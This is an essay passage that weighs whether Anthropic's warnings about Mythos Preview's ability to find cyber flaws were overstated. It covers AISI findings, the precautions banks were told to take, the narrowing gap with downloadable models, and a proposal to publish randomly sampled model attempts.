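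The charge of exaggeration is stronger against specific numbers, such as Anthropic's poorly supported estimate of over a thousand more critical flaws. The company had an incentive to publish a large number. For a supervisor, AISI's independent finding that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models is better evidence than anything in Anthropic's announcement.

False alarms do harm. A bank that installs updates in a hurry can break its own systems, which is why the British authorities told firms to manage the risks of faster patching. Staff who work on one threat have less time for others, and boards that hear "unprecedented" every few months may stop listening. The harm is greatest when a warning leaves out the conditions under which it applies, because readers then cannot tell which systems to leave alone.

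But most of the basic precautions that AISI and the authorities recommended in response also help against ordinary criminals, so a bank that followed this advice would have wasted relatively little if the danger turned out to be overstated.

There is also little time to prepare. AISI found that in 2025, models that anyone can download were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models at cyber tasks, and that the gap has since narrowed. The Decoder put it at about four months in a July headline. The ECB gave banks until 31 October to submit plans, nearly seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If the four-month gap holds, attackers could have had a downloadable model of similar skill, which no company could withdraw, before those plans were due. Waiting for proof of harm would have left banks even less time.

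Developers could make their warnings more credible by publishing results they had not selected. Schneier and Lie's complaint about a "highlight reel" would be much weaker if Anthropic had included a random sample of the model's attempts, including failures and false alarms. Signatories of the EU code already have to draw such samples for the AI Office. They could publish the sampled attempts that reveal no unpatched flaw and state how many they had to withhold.
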